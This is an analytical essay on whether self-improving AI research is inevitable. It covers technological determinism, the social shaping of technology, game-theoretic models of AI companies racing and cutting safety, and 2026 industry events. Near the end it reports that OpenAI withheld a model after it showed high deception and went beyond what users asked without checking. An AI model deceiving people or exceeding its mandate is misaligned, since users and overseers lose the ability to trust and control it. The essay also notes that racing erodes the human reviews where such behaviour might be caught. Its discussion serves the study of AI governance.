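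His other evidence comes from societies that had little or no contact. Hunters in South America and Southeast Asia both invented the blowgun, along with padded poison darts, a quill to carry them in and the same odd stance, with both hands near the mouth. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric inventions that arose separately in three regions, 22 of which also appeared in the Americas. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which these inventions appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of that order is necessary, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread, but pottery also came before metalwork every time, though metalwork doesn't obviously require it.

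### "The future of AI is already written"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply these arguments to AI. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds virtual workplaces to automate jobs. Their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, who may be easier to hire if they think that refusing the work would change nothing.

Some proponents of technological determinism compare technological development to the "tech tree" of strategy games, in which each invention unlocks others, and say that people discover this tree rather than design it. They cite inventions that different people made independently at about the same time, such as aluminium production, the telephone and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both ran for the first time in the spring of 1937. They also note that the Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519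 found irrigation, currency, street grids and a standing army much like their own. For AI, they cite GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after the necessary computing power became available.

Luke Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but used it only on toys. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but they could still have used wheelbarrows. The Incas did have llamas, but loaded them with packs instead. A determinist can say that the wheel eventually reached Mexico, but the Spanish brought it. Drago also notes that GPT-4 depended on choices that didn't maximise anyone's profit, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind modern language models and the donations that launched OpenAI. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That is probably an overestimate, since other groups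 were interested in similar methods, but even a five-year difference would matter a great deal to a government trying to prepare.

Barnett and colleagues deny that people control where technology goes. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. They say the United States nearly gave up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. They add that censors failed to stop Protestantism by controlling the printing press, that smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and that American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years. They accept that the world has held back human cloning so far, but argue that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

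The printing, machinery and encryption cases all concern the spread or use of something that already existed. They are good evidence that a company's lead in self-improving AI would not last, but weaker evidence that nobody could prevent the first such system. Drago objects that the essay's thesis has narrowed from all technologies to those that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage. If the only evidence of such an advantage is that somebody built the technology, no example could count against the thesis. This is a fair criticism of the historical cases, but people can also estimate a technology's advantage before it is built. Many AI developers expect full RSI to bring large gains quickly, and a company or state that forgoes those gains may lose to a rival that doesn't. If the narrower thesis is right, self-improving AI is harder to hold back than cloning.

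Drago's example of steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power long before they were competitive, and the costs fell as production grew. A determinist could point out that renewables spread only once they were cheap, so incentives still decided the outcome, but people had changed those incentives on purpose.

Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more sympathetic and describes himself as a technodeterminist "compared to most". He believes that growing rice, which needs shared irrigation, produces different societies from growing wheat. But he points out that much of the world's water is not at the bottom of a valley. Some sits in lakes, and some has stayed frozen for over a million years. He also notes that Canada and Australia became independent from Britain slowly and peacefully, whereas India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds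 of thousands. Even if independence was bound to come, how it came mattered enormously, and Keller thinks the same is true of automation.

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable by comparing two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. AI research has the same bottleneck if a person must approve every experiment. Drago thinks AI that assists people could still compete, because talented researchers are scarce enough for their choices to matter, and because people who fear replacement will pay for tools that keep them useful. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI models that each serve one person.

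Drago wrote in October 2025, when he could reasonably say that agents were less useful than assistants. A year later, OpenAI's agents were finishing almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. Drago's idea also fits AI research worse than most work, because the developer is the buyer of the tool, and it wants faster progress and doesn't need to stay employable. He also argues that nobody who truly believed full automation was inevitable would need to recruit for it. But a determinist might want it sooner, or want a share of the profits.

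Barnett and colleagues argue much more briefly that full automation is desirable, predicting great abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Keller complains that they offer no evidence for this. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett estimated a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that redistribution, investments and charity would support people, although Barnett has acknowledged that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution. Since Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay automation, they also need to show that speed is better. Delay would lead to more deaths if cures came later but might save lives if it made the systems safer, and they don't weigh these effects against each other.

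### What the lists leave out

Ogburn and Thomas, Merton and Potter all started with successful inventions and asked how many people had achieved each one. This method can show that several people often achieve the same invention, but not what share of feasible technologies people build, because nobody has a list of the ones that no one tried. The prehistoric comparison has the same limit, since it included an invention only if at least three regions had made it.

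A simple model shows how much this could matter. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people reaching into a tree with a thousand apples. If each hand lands on an apple at random, the number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one and 264 get two or more. Someone who looked only at the picked apples would find that 42% had attracted several people, and might decide that every apple was bound to be picked, even though more than a third were still on the tree.

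The psychologist Dean Simonton found that 1,546 cases of multiple discovery fit this kind of distribution, and Kelly cites the result as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. They may well be, but the same distribution implies that many possible inventions were missed. If Potter's 38% came from such a process, each possible invention would have been made about 0.89 times on average, and roughly 41% would never have been made. That figure is only an illustration, because the model treats all inventions as equally easy and attractive, which they aren't. Someone may also still make the missing inventions.

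Some technologies appeared long after their precursors. An online historical tech tree, described by its maker in Asterisk, links more than 1,550 technologies, found mostly through Wikipedia. People had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and blown glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The tree shows what each invention grew out of, but its maker says nobody can use it to predict the next major invention.

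Self-improving AI is unlikely to take that long to develop once it is feasible. People have discussed it since the 1960s, its importance is obvious, and several rich companies are working towards it, so Clancy would expect it to be among the inventions with the most duplication. If OpenAI gave up, its rivals would carry on. But a law that bound every developer would restrain those rivals too. Its effect would be closer to that of a lack of generators, which would have held back both Charles Hall and Héroult, than to that of Hall's death, which would have left Héroult still working on the problem.

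## How social choices shape technology

A society can decide what its engineers build by passing a law that binds every developer. Since the 1980s, many sociologists and historians have argued that societies make such decisions all the time, mostly without laws, through what customers want, what managers fear and what governments pay for. On this view, called social shaping, institutions, interests and choices determine which feasible technologies people build and in what form.

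Evidence that people can shape a technology's form does not show that they can choose which technologies are developed. For example, people who could choose between two kinds of bicycle may have had no real choice about whether to have bicycles at all. Most of the famous case studies are about form, but anyone who hopes to prevent self-improving AI, rather than get a better version of it, needs evidence that people can refuse a technology.

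### The bicycle and the refrigerator

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) treats a finished design as the outcome of a negotiation between social groups. Each group interprets the same object differently and so has different problems with it. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility". Designers try solutions, and the negotiation ends in "closure" when the groups consider the problem solved, whether or not an engineer would agree.

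Around 1880 the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its riders were mostly young men with money and nerve who wanted sport. Convention kept women from riding it, and it was a poor choice for anyone who wanted safe transport. Manufacturers tried many alternatives, including tricycles, modified high-wheelers and low bicycles with a chain to the rear wheel. Lawson's chain-driven Bicyclette now looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the designs that now look like dead ends. Pinch and Bijker therefore describe the invention of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898.

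Dunlop and other supporters of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists on high-wheelers didn't think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. When it was first fitted to a racing bicycle, the crowd jeered until the bicycle outpaced all its rivals. Soon no serious racer would compete on anything else. In Pinch and Bijker's account, the tyre had become the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. They add that this outcome wasn't inevitable, since a race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads.

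The bicycle might well have ended up looking different, but cycling spread even though opponents threw stones at cyclists and pushed sticks into their wheels. The air tyre won over its opponents by winning races, as a determinist would expect, but people had some choice about which contest to judge it by. Likewise, full RSI will look like a success if AI companies judge a model only by how quickly it can produce a better one, but like a failure if they also insist on understanding each new model.

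*The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), a collection edited by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, connects designs to profit, state spending and relations between men and women. In one chapter, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains why electric refrigerators, which hum, beat silent gas ones. In the 1920s American manufacturers could cool food with a compressor driven by an electric motor, or with a small gas flame that kept ammonia circulating with almost no moving parts. General Electric, which profited from anything that increased the use of electricity, spent heavily on developing and advertising the compressor. The gas-refrigerator companies had far less money, and the main one, Servel, stopped making them in the 1950s. Cowan concluded that the compressor won because its backers were richer and more aggressive, not because it suited kitchens better. This is good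 evidence that the best design doesn't always win, though American households would have had refrigerators either way.

### Automating the machinist

After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to make a lathe or milling machine run by itself. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made one part while a tape recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on punched tape. General Electric had a working record-playback system in the 1940s, but numerical control won. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble attributed this partly to the US Air Force, which paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors. He also argued that managers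 liked numerical control because it took decisions away from unionised machinists. One objection is that numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could make by hand, so there would have been nothing to record.

This case comes closer to refusal, because companies abandoned a working technology. But they could do so because numerical control did much the same job. The nearest equivalent in AI research would be a choice between systems that depend on researchers' judgement and systems that replace it. A government that was a big enough customer could influence that choice, as the Air Force did, but some form of automated AI research would go ahead either way.

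### Choices that become hard to reverse

Economists call it "path dependence" when small early events settle a later outcome. Paul David's 1985 example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. David thought this had kept out a faster layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that some of the best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout probably came from Dvorak himself, and that a 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists.

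W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how such a process could work in general. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer technology A or technology B by 10 points. Every sale of a technology adds one point to its value for all later buyers, because there are more spare parts and more people who can repair it. At first, buyers follow their own tastes. But once B has sold 11 more units than A, even people who prefer A choose B, and A never sells again. The lead goes up and down at random until one technology is 11 ahead, which takes 121 sales on average. One technology is bound to win eventually, but nobody can tell in advance which.

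However, every buyer in Arthur's model has to take one technology or the other. If they could also buy nothing, each sale would make buying nothing less attractive. Path dependence might therefore explain why companies stay with one AI design, but it doesn't follow that they could have done without AI. Companies have built chips and software around today's language models, so a different design, such as the one LeCun proposed, starts at a large disadvantage.

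The historian Thomas Hughes argued that a large system is fairly easy to change when it is young, but gains "technological momentum" as it acquires factories, trained staff, debts and political allies. His early example was the German chemical company BASF, which built high-pressure plants to make ammonia and expanded them during the First World War to supply explosives. After the war, to keep its engineers and equipment busy, it used similar methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than petrol from oil wells. In 1933 IG Farben, the group that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the fuel. Hughes thought the momentum of this investment helped to explain the deal.

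Momentum is a reason to act early. Companies could more easily agree to hold back from full RSI before they have reorganised their laboratories around it and borrowed money against the results. But David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people usually don't know early on what a technology will do, and by the time they find out, it is expensive to change. Hughes's cases also concern systems that somebody built, so although they suggest that refusing is easiest at the start, they don't suggest that anyone will refuse.

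### Whose choice it is

In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, Winner (1993) accused social constructivists of an "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He argued that they explain how one design came to prevail but seldom ask how it then affects people's communities and everyday lives. A history of self-improving AI written in this style might describe the arguments inside the laboratories in detail but leave out how the technology affected everyone else.

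He also objected that constructivists treat society as a collection of groups without asking who has power. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, trace part of this problem to the method for identifying groups. Bijker's later work recommends interviewing a few participants, asking them which other groups matter, and continuing until the list is complete. A group that others have shut out may never appear on it. Klein and Kleinman add that Bijker describes groups reaching agreement without explaining why some get their way. He discusses patent battles over electric lighting, for example, but not why some companies were able to defend their patents and others weren't.

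This criticism matters for AI because "society can choose" may be true even if hardly anyone in society has a say. Most people who would live with the results of full RSI don't work for a frontier AI company, supply its chips or own its shares. But concentrated power can make restraint easier, because fewer people have to agree to it.

### Competition as a filter

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to reconcile determinists with their critics. Scholars who study individual people and decisions usually find choice, while those who study centuries find patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe compared these scholars to scientists studying water. Some explain waves by the wind and others by falling rocks. An eccentric colleague reports that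 the water is highest whenever the Moon is overhead. He can't explain how the Moon does this, but the others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern.

Dafoe attributes the large patterns in technology to military and economic competition. People can try out many machines and ways of living, but they need resources to keep going and may have to defend themselves. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals have to follow or risk losing their resources to it. The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device merely opens a door and doesn't compel anyone to enter. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

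Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gun-making under central control and, he says, paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Lords kept stocks of guns and farmers used them against wild animals, so his claim that Japan lost the technology goes too far. But Japan did fall far behind Europe in weapons, and for two centuries the sea protected it from the consequences. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

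He takes a less violent example from Hughes. Britain long preferred small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government. Around the First World War, London alone had 65 electricity suppliers using ten frequencies. The war made the drawbacks of this arrangement much harder to ignore, and in 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid.

Dafoe emphasises that determinism may hold at a large scale even if it fails at a small one. His mechanism implies some further conditions:

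- The question is about many groups over a long period, not about what one company does this year.
- The technology gives its users a real advantage in wealth or military strength.
- Competitors can reach a group that abstains, whether by invading it or by taking its customers.
- At least one group adopts the technology, and nothing stops it from using the advantage against the others.

Full RSI would probably give its owner a large advantage, and AI companies are not shielded from their competitors as Japan was by the sea. Laws and treaties could still change the last condition by preventing anyone from adopting full RSI or profiting from it. Dafoe also says that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politics. Competition may also take a long time to force adoption. If a country could abstain from full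 RSI for as long as Japan held out, its researchers would have generations to work on safety.

Dafoe is sceptical about strong claims of path dependence. He thinks even large early investments in wind power or electric cars would often have made little difference, because costs and benefits matter more in the end. He does think people can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, engineers could have designed seat belts before cars, and he sees AI safety research as a similar attempt to have protection ready in time. But this requires identifying two workable paths and predicting where each leads, which is very hard.

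Competition can influence governments and companies that have never suffered a defeat. They imagine what a rival would do to them and change course in advance. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, in which engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. Acting on predictions spares governments and companies some disasters, but the predictions may be wrong.

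### Predictions that help to come true

Robert Merton, the sociologist who thought multiple discovery was normal, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his 1948 example, depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, and it fails because they all withdraw their money.

The best-known example in computing is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. Dafoe cites this regularity as the kind of pattern that people's intentions don't easily explain.

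But people worked hard to keep Moore's law regular. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and none of them wants to be ready years before the others. Moore's forecast gave them a common timetable. A chip-maker that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts on schedule had to keep up, and suppliers could invest years ahead because they knew roughly when their customers would need the next machine. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that listed what each part of the process had to achieve by which year and which problems nobody yet knew how to solve. MacKenzie argued that a trend like this is an institution, which lasts because people expect it to last and invest accordingly.

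Keeping to the timetable was expensive, and companies had to keep deciding to pay for it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Expectations alone were not enough, though. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. The industry had strong incentives to reach that speed, but overheating held ordinary chips to around 4 gigahertz for years.

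This complicates one of Dafoe's points about AI. He argues that the main ideas behind neural networks could not be developed until computing was cheap. Once it was cheap enough, he thinks, somebody was very likely to make the breakthroughs, because any doctoral student could experiment. If he is right, no single researcher had much effect on when modern AI arrived. But the chip industry did, because it had spent decades making sure computing got cheaper on schedule.

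Forecasts of self-improving AI could work in a similar way. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 gives its rivals, suppliers and investors a date to plan around. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, for example by frightening a government into passing a law. That is less likely if people assume there is nothing to decide. Dotson (2015) argues that belief in technological determinism biases politics towards adapting to new technologies instead of making decisions about them.

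### How views of history divide the AI debate

Some forecasters treat Moore's law as a model for technology in general, or even for the history of the universe. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such views of history, more than technical knowledge, divide people who debate the future of AI. They call those who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "sceptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong sceptics think nobody can usefully make such forecasts.

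In 1909, before computers existed, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave three reasons to expect machines to surpass people: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines would improve themselves, and people want an advantage over their competitors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but believes that a steeper curve always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks that progress as a whole is also an S-curve and that we are somewhere in the middle. The early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential, which makes it hard to predict where growth will level off. In 2005 Modis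 himself expected internet use to level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini think that anyone with a view on AI's future has to answer three questions, at least implicitly, and that science can't prove the answers to any of them. Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we tell? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict? And will new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles? Progress accelerates if they do and stagnates if obstacles grow faster. Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years is a reason to take stagnation seriously.

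That seems right for claims about the whole of history, but less so for claims about self-improving AI. METR could estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving without a theory of progress across all of history. Evidence has also weakened some of the sceptics' arguments. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that learning from humans wouldn't produce better-than-human performance. Two years later, Claude could speed up a training program far more than a skilled person does in a day's work.

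Fisher and Severini's most useful argument is that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They hope that more doubt would leave governments and companies more room to choose. It might, but a company doesn't have to think that full RSI is certain to race for it. If success were worth a trillion dollars and the attempt cost a hundred billion, a one in five chance of success would make the attempt look worthwhile. Doubt would reduce the pressure to race only if it greatly lowered companies' estimate of that chance, or if they also doubted that they could control what they had built.

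## Whether commercial competition forces companies to automate AI research

A company can have good reason to automate its research whether or not it believes self-improving AI is inevitable. Faster research gives it better models, which attract customers and investors. Their money pays for more computing power, which speeds up research again by letting the company run more experiments. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in an S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. The accounts show how strong most of these links are at Anthropic.

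### From research to revenue and back

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier rate. Each year, a rival that stayed at the earlier rate would fall behind by a year of its own progress. If the leader improved at only 1.3 times the earlier rate, the bottom of METR's range, the rival would still fall almost four months behind each year. It could copy some of the leader's methods, but the leader would keep finding new ones.

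Customers seem to notice such gaps quickly. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business site, gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, collects press reports on the filing, including a total of $33.2 billion for the first nine months. Revenue therefore grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth probably slowed because Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. Customers could switch fairly easily, since about 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges. One quarter isn't much evidence, and 47% is still strong growth for three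 months, but the slowdown fits the idea that customers pay for the best model rather than a good one.

Most of the money goes on computing. According to Huxiu, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Because revenue grew, the company still spent more in those six months (about $7.8 billion) than in all of 2025 (about $7.3 billion). It has also committed to more than $530 billion of computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Rivals are spending heavily too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, in June, but said the lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. By the third quarter, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI.

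These commitments make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. Even the lower total averages $53 billion to $66 billion a year, while the company's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, so it needs to keep growing. But Anthropic could afford to hold back for a while. It has about $131 billion on hand, enough for roughly two years of such payments without any revenue, ignoring salaries and other costs. Its outside shareholders also can't force it to race, because its seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust will appoint most of the board. If it held back, it would probably lose its place among the leaders, and Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

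Competition also puts the most pressure on the work that people still do, since by Amdahl's law that work now limits how fast the whole research process can go. A manager who wants to catch up with a rival will therefore look first for time to save in code reviews and approvals, which are also the main places where somebody might notice a model behaving strangely.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, each decide whether to automate their research or hold back. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

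| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B holds back from automating AI research, company A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and nothing by holding back. Automating is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both automate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean when they say that competition leaves companies no choice. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each company would do better by breaking its promise.

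But a company that automates alone might lose control of its system and suffer along with everyone else. Suppose this danger cuts the lone automator's payoff from 4 to 2. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A, while automating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is now better if *p* is more than one half. If the danger were so great that the lone automator got nothing, holding back would be better if *p* were more than one quarter.

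Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt with two stable outcomes, one where everyone builds AI to protect themselves from everyone else's and one where nobody builds it because they all fear disaster.

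In a stag hunt, the outcome can depend on what companies believe about each other. With the same technology and payoffs, both will automate if each thinks the other is 80% likely to automate, and both will hold back if each thinks the other is 80% likely to hold back. If they automate, anyone who called the race inevitable will seem to have been right, as with the bank run in Merton's example.

Restraint gets harder as the number of companies grows. If five companies all have to hold back, and each treats its four rivals' decisions as independent, it must think each rival about 84% likely to hold back for there to be an even chance that all four will. A single company that doubts the danger can also make restraint fail. If B's managers think the danger is exaggerated, they are still playing the prisoner's dilemma, so they will automate whatever A does. A then does better by automating too,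 however frightened its managers are. Restraint therefore requires every company that is able to compete to be worried, unless something else stops those that aren't.

### What repetition can and can't do

Companies compete repeatedly, which can make restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company holds back until the other automates, and then automates for good. A company that breaks this arrangement gains 1 at first, by getting 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. If each round counts for a fraction *d* as much as the one before, the later losses total 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which equals or exceeds the gain when *d* is at least one third. Most companies value next year at more than a third of this year, so restraint might look easy to sustain.

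The threat of retaliation works only if the other company can still retaliate. Suppose a company that automates alone may get so far ahead that its rival never catches up, and then collects 4 in every round. If there is a 50% chance of this, *d* has to be at least two thirds for restraint to hold. If the chance is two thirds or more, restraint fails however patient the companies are. Many people expect full RSI to provide a decisive lead, so repetition is least likely to sustain restraint in the case where restraint matters most.

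Secrecy causes a similar problem. If a company takes two rounds to notice that its rival has automated, *d* has to be at least 58% instead of 33%. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company has a huge incentive to continue quietly because it could take the lead from those that stop.

### Cutting corners on safety

A company that decides to race also has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

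Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, all *n* of them choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and if it would have won, lowering safety only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them or when they dislike one another more. Once μ is at least *en*, lowering safety gains so little that they all choose full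 safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams have more information. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell when cutting corners would help them win. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind. If each team knows only its own, the weak teams take risks. More teams usually mean more danger, but in this last case extra teams can reduce it if capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak team is then less likely to win. For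 example, with the relative importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five.

Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies, so the exact percentages mean little. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, but an AI system that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Still, AI companies do publish test results that let rivals estimate roughly how far ahead a company is, and the leading companies are often close together, which is when the model predicts a leader will take risks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust. Their model assumes that every team races, so it can show how competition makes AI more dangerous but not whether competition makes anyone build it.

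### What the companies have done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

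If the companies are in a stag hunt, signing the statement was useful because each now has more reason to think that the others would hold back too. But signing required little of them, since the statement calls for tools that would make a slowdown possible and doesn't commit any company to using them. OpenAI had taken a similar position in June, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its view that no single laboratory should decide how fast AI develops and that democratic governments must set the rules.

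Anthropic argues that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front and might make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, agrees that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this argument ignores many other effects a pause might have.

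The objection is good if the companies are in a stag hunt. A pause that costs a company real money is much better evidence of its intentions than a signature, so it might persuade a worried rival to hold back as well. It might also persuade a government that the danger is real. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the rival would take the lead. Anthropic's argument is therefore strong against a long pause while some competitor doesn't share its fears, but much weaker against a short pause that the company could easily reverse. Amodei seems to have accepted part of this by November, when he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by some weeks.

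On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two related models in the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

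A day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra 6.1, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The decision is good evidence that competition doesn't dictate every release, even when a company's rivals are close behind. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a deceptive model might have lost it more customers than a late one. It said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that refuses to sell a model can also still automate its research, so the decision is weak evidence about whether a company would give up an advantage in research speed. Jackson credits OpenAI but thinks it would be idiotic to rely on companies to keep making such decisions, since Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong incentives to ignore safety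 concerns and catch up.

Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a company publishes a safety technique, others can adopt it, and talented people may prefer to work at a company that behaves responsibly. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

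This probably happens with practices that are visible and require little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for holding back automated research, because companies would have to give up much more and many researchers want to work with the best tools. Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, because a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If so, Anthropic has less reason to stay in the lead and a weaker case against pausing on its own.

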